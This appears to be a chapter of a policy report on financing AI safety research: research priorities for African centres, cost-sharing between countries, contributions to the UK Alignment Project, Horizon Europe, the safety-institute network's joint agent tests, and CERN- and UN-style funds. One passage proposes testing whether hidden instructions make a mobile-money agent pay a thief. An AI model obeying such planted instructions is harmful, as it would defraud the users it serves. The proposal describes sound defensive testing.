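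The case for starting with present harms is strong. The victims already exist, so a local team can interview them and test whether a remedy works. Few people elsewhere will do this research if Africans don't. By contrast, companies with hundreds of researchers haven't discovered how to control a frontier model, and a small team in Cape Town that can't examine one is unlikely to do so.

ILINA's founders and fellows, who are Africans, take the other side, and their case is also reasonable. A pandemic started with the help of AI would also reach Kenya, and African governments have votes in the international bodies that might make rules about it. Legal research on those rules needs hardly any computing power. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian author, is closer to ILINA's side because it calls for the region to adapt ideas about catastrophic risk.

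A centre's choice of research should depend partly on what its researchers can add from where they are. In technical work, local knowledge is most useful for studying fraud, bias and poor performance in African languages, so a centre with four or five scientists should probably begin with those. In law and diplomacy, a Kenyan who understands the risk of losing control of AI may be more useful than another expert in London, because the Kenyan delegation needs someone to brief it. Aid agencies and donors concerned with catastrophic risks have separate budgets, so cutting research on either local harms or catastrophic risks wouldn't necessarily free money for the other.

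Some experiments would be useful to both sides. A team could adapt Singapore's test of hidden instructions to mobile money, with the user writing in Kiswahili, and record how often the agent pays a thief. A bank in Nairobi would want that result this year, and a researcher worried about loss of control would want to know whether the agent stopped when its user told it to.

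## Sharing the cost between countries

A bank in Manila could use the results of a Kenyan experiment on mobile-money fraud without paying for it. Other countries can use most published safety research in the same way. That is good for the world, but it gives every finance ministry a reason to wait for another country to pay.

Suppose countries benefit from AI safety research in proportion to the size of their economies. Canada produces about 2% of the world's output, so it would get about 2 cents of every dollar of benefit. A Canadian government that counted only the benefit to Canadians would reject any project that returned less than $50 to the world for each dollar spent. The American government would need a return of only about $4, because the US economy is more than a quarter of the total. But if all countries shared the cost in the same proportions, Canada would pay 2% of the cost for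 2% of the benefit, and it would gain from every project worth more than it cost.

This leaves out what a country gains from doing the research itself, such as trained people and early access to new models. Those gains are probably a large part of why any country pays for it.

### Canada and Australia join a British fund

The simplest way to share costs is to put money into a fund that another country already runs, as Canada did with AISI's Alignment Project.

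The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million (about US$36 million) over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That was about 2% of the C$2.4 billion the government had just set aside for AI. The institute is an office in the industry ministry, and other organisations do most of its research. The National Research Council, a state laboratory, does projects the government requests, while the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds projects that scientists propose.

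CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half of the institute's budget. In 2025 it awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). The projects include a tool to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, work on protecting vulnerable users of companion chatbots, and a study of how reliable 11 leading models are. They received a modest average of C$200,000 each, and at that rate of spending the C$27 million would last more than 11 years.

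In July 2025 Canada promised the Alignment Project C$1 million, paid through CIFAR (Government of Canada, 2025). That is about £550,000, or 2% of the fund's eventual £27 million. The money went to four projects in Canada, each receiving C$165,000 for one year with a possible second (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000. The remaining C$340,000 would extend only two projects, so CIFAR will need more money if all four deserve to continue.

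One of the four, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, concerns failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model fails once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of showing no failures. Statisticians have tools for estimating such small probabilities, and Jiang wants to apply them to language models. Another Alberta project is about whether corrective training reliably removes bad behaviour that appears after a model's release. At the University of Toronto, Yonatan Kahn will train models on simulated particle-physics data. Because the researchers know exactly what produced the data, they can check whether a model has learned the real pattern.

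Canada's money stayed with Canadian researchers, so the partnership shared costs only to a limited extent. Canada gained computing, expert support and a place in a larger programme without having to set up its own alignment fund. That is a good deal for a small funder, but it depends on the host. When AISI dropped its second round, Canada lost the chance to repeat the arrangement in 2026.

Australia also backs the Alignment Project, but the UK AI Security Institute does not say how much Australia contributes. The amount is unlikely to be large, because Australia's own institute has A$29.9 million over four years and only A$3.5 million in its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. Even if the Australian institute had given its entire first-year budget, it would have supplied about 6% of the fund.

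Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. It tests models, advises regulators and works with the country's signals intelligence agency and its national science agency, CSIRO. The Australian Government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* describes the institute's memorandum with the UK's AISI, which provides for joint research but specifies no funding.

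In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, argues that the institute has too little funding to contribute much to global testing. She points out that AISI gets 16 times as much and, as a result, had early access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. This is a useful argument to put to a finance minister because she describes something Australia would get for its money. But AISI's early start and well-known researchers must also have helped, and Australia can't buy an early start now.

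As a share of GDP, Canada's original budget is about a sixth of what Britain spends on AISI, and Australia's is about a seventh. Canada may be starting to catch up. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in June 2026, promises another C$50 million to expand its institute's research and model testing. If the government spends it over five years, the institute's yearly budget will double.

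### Europe's common research budget

EU members agree in advance how to share the cost of research, whether or not it concerns AI. They pay into the EU budget largely according to national income, and the research programme Horizon Europe distributes about €93 billion of it between 2021 and 2027, with no national quotas. Organisations from at least three countries usually have to apply together. Outside experts rank the proposals, and the European Commission aims to sign the grants within eight months of the application deadline.

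Little of this money is specifically for AI safety. In 2024 the Commission offered €15 million for research on explainable and robust AI, and €50 million in the same round for expanding what large AI models can do. It says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and a related programme, so the €15 million was about 1.5% of one year's spending. The true share for safety is higher because other calls cover parts of the subject, such as a call in the 2025 programme for better ways to assess the abilities and risks of general-purpose models.

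The EU's AI Office instead buys research through contracts. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and in 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety. Five of the six contracts were for work on particular risks, including loss of control, hacking, manipulation, and chemical and biological weapons. The sixth was for software for testing agents. Contracts suit a regulator because it knows what it needs and when, but they are a poor way to find ideas that nobody at the AI Office has had.

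Countries outside the EU can join Horizon Europe as associates by paying a contribution linked to the size of their economy, plus a fee. Britain has been an associate since 2024. Canada and South Korea have joined the part that covers digital technology, and Japan finished negotiating similar terms in December 2025. Their researchers can compete for the same grants as researchers in the EU, although the Commission can exclude some or all associates from a sensitive call for proposals. Researchers in many poorer countries, including Kenya, can receive grants without their governments paying anything. Americans can usually take part only with their own funding.

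Horizon Europe is the closest thing these governments have to a common research fund. It already has reviewers, contracts and a rule for dividing costs. A €100 million call for alignment and interpretability research would need no new treaty and would be more than three times the size of the Alignment Project. The eight-month wait for funding would do little harm to research that takes several years.

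### A network without a common budget

The international network of AI safety institutes has no comparable budget, and each member pays for its own work. Ten members started the network in San Francisco in November 2024, and all were still listed in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

At its launch, the network announced "more than $11 million" for research on fake images, video and other synthetic content. The sum combined separate pledges, which NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists.

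| Funder | Promise |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8 million, partly for other AI work in poorer countries |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| CSIRO, Australia | A$2.2 million ($1.42 million) a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and foundations | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These promises total $11.27 million if South Korea's and Australia's are counted for a single year. Governments promised about 62% of that, and the largest government promise came from USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. The joint announcement couldn't protect USAID's money because it had never left the American aid budget. If the members had first paid into a common account, at least the money already in it would have remained available for the research.

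The network has been better at sharing work. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, in November 2024, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore later led the tests in ten languages and the tests on fraud and data leaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes how several institutes divided up the experiment in the hacking part of the third exercise.

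Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two AI agents on the same two sets of hacking problems. They began with identical settings and ten attempts at each task, and then each changed different settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), produced almost no additional successes. Making the agents' choices more random made one perform worse and barely affected the other. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to read the transcripts, which showed that faults in the test machines had interfered with 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed.

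That last finding probably justified the exercise. An institute that looked only at the scores would have underestimated what the agents could do, and it might have told a minister that they were safer than they were. Each country contributed some staff time and computing. But this arrangement works only for projects that the institutes can split into small pieces, and it does not fund anyone's salary for the next five years.

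In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and is more accurate, because the network mostly works out how to test models and has done little joint work on making them safer.

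The United States, the network's first chair, remains a member, but with a narrower purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that US CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests. A government is entitled to do that in a discussion group, but it would be more awkward on the board of a common fund, where the other members would wonder whether a grant served the research or American interests.

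The network finished its first full guide to good practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's institute that evaluators who are short of time and money should decide, before starting, which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. Members could apply the same advice to joint projects, so that ten countries don't spend time on a test that would change nobody's decision.

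### A fund shared by rivals

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the meetings of Chinese and Western scientists behind the one-third rule, made a more ambitious proposal in Venice in September 2024. They called for a set of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, financed by governments, foundations and companies, to pay for independent safety research and for ways to check other countries' claims about their AI.

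The scientists wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Even 1% of the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI companies in 2025 would be $3.4 billion a year, nearly twice what the foundations in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give in 2026. The Venice statement doesn't specify a formula for contributions or who would choose the projects. No government yet appears willing to start such a fund, and the American and Chinese governments have agreed only to talk.

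A much smaller version seems possible. Since 1972 the United States and Israel have run a joint science foundation. They contributed equally to its endowment, and the income pays for research by teams from both countries. An endowment of $500 million that earned 4% would provide $20 million a year for verification research. Unlike the money USAID promised, the endowment would already be paid in, so neither parliament could cut the funding in its next budget. Either government could still block the work by refusing visas or export licences.

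Verification is also the area where equal payments make the most sense. Neither Chinese nor American officials will trust an inspection method that only the other country has paid for and tested, so it is in each government's own interest to pay half.

### A CERN for AI safety

People who want countries to do AI research together usually take CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Under its founding convention, each member contributes according to its average net national income over three years. Net national income is roughly what a country's people and companies earn in a year, after allowing for wear and tear on buildings and machines. The CERN Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to cap any member's share, or to reduce it in special circumstances. Each member has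 one vote, including Germany, which pays about a fifth of the total.

The table applies the basic rule to an AI safety laboratory with a budget of $100 million a year, enough to fund about 16 of the 25-person centres costed earlier. It uses rounded GDP figures instead of net national income and counts France as part of the EU.

| Member of the network | Yearly share with the United States | Yearly share without it |
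|---|---|---|
| United States | $46.2 million | none |
| EU | $31.4 million | $58.4 million |
| Japan | $6.4 million | $11.9 million |
| Britain | $6.0 million | $11.1 million |
| Canada | $3.4 million | $6.4 million |
| South Korea | $2.8 million | $5.3 million |
| Australia | $2.7 million | $5.0 million |
| Singapore | $0.9 million | $1.7 million |
| Kenya | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |

Without the United States, every other country's share would rise by about 86%. Britain could still pay its share with about a seventh of AISI's budget. But Australia's share would be as large as its own institute's average yearly budget, and Canada's nearly as large as its institute's original budget, so both would have to double their spending or close the institutes they have just built. Kenya's share of $0.4 million is small for a treasury but probably more than the Cape Town hub gets in a year. A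 power like CERN's to reduce a poor member's contribution would be useful here.

The voting rule would cause more trouble, because the EU would pay 58% of the cost and have one vote out of eight. CERN's large members accept something similar because they all want the same accelerators and none could easily afford them alone. In AI safety, a large member might prefer to spend the money at home, where it can choose the research questions. For big decisions, the founders could require support from both a majority of members and members that pay most of the cost, although without the United States this would give the EU a veto.

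CERN also exists because particle physicists need one enormous machine, which safety researchers mostly don't. Teams in Toronto and Seoul can study the same open-weight model on rented chips. They lack access to the internals of frontier models, but a new building wouldn't provide that. The case for a shared laboratory would be stronger if companies agreed to let its staff examine their models under a single set of security rules. Ten governments asking for that access together would have more influence than Australia asking alone.

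Most plans for a "CERN for AI" are for something far bigger, a public laboratory that would build its own frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a European version would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. Under the same formula, without the United States, Britain would owe about €1.2 billion a year, roughly 17 times AISI's budget. Researchers would then have a frontier model whose internals they could study freely. But the laboratory would also be another developer in the AI race, under pressure from ministers to produce a competitive model quickly.

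European politicians have used the name "CERN for AI" for projects that have little to do with safety. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan for giant AI computing centres to a CERN for AI. Late that year the Commission started a €107 million pilot called RAISE, which mainly helps scientists in other fields use AI. Governments haven't agreed to build a shared laboratory for AI safety.

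### The UN's fund for poorer countries

The United Nations aims instead to help countries that have few AI researchers and little computing power. In September 2024, an advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing. Guterres then suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, and asked for $3 billion at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Contributions from governments, companies and foundations would be voluntary, so the target is a poor guide to how much support any country would receive.

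Safety is only a small part of the plan. Most of the money would help people use and build AI, which is a reasonable priority for a country where few hospitals have reliable computers. But 1% of the $3 billion would be $30 million, nearly enough to run a 25-person safety centre for five years at London salaries and more than enough at Nairobi salaries. The fund's founders could reserve that 1% from the start, before the whole budget is spent on computing.

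Voluntary funds are the most vulnerable to free-riding, because a country that gives nothing loses only some goodwill. CERN's founders addressed this problem with a convention that took effect only once the ratifying countries accounted for at least 75% of the contributions, so no parliament risked paying for a laboratory that the others had abandoned. A donor to the UN fund could make a similar promise on its own. Canada, for example, could offer $20 million on condition that other governments first pledge $500 million. It would pay nothing if they refused, and the offer would give each of them a reason to contribute.
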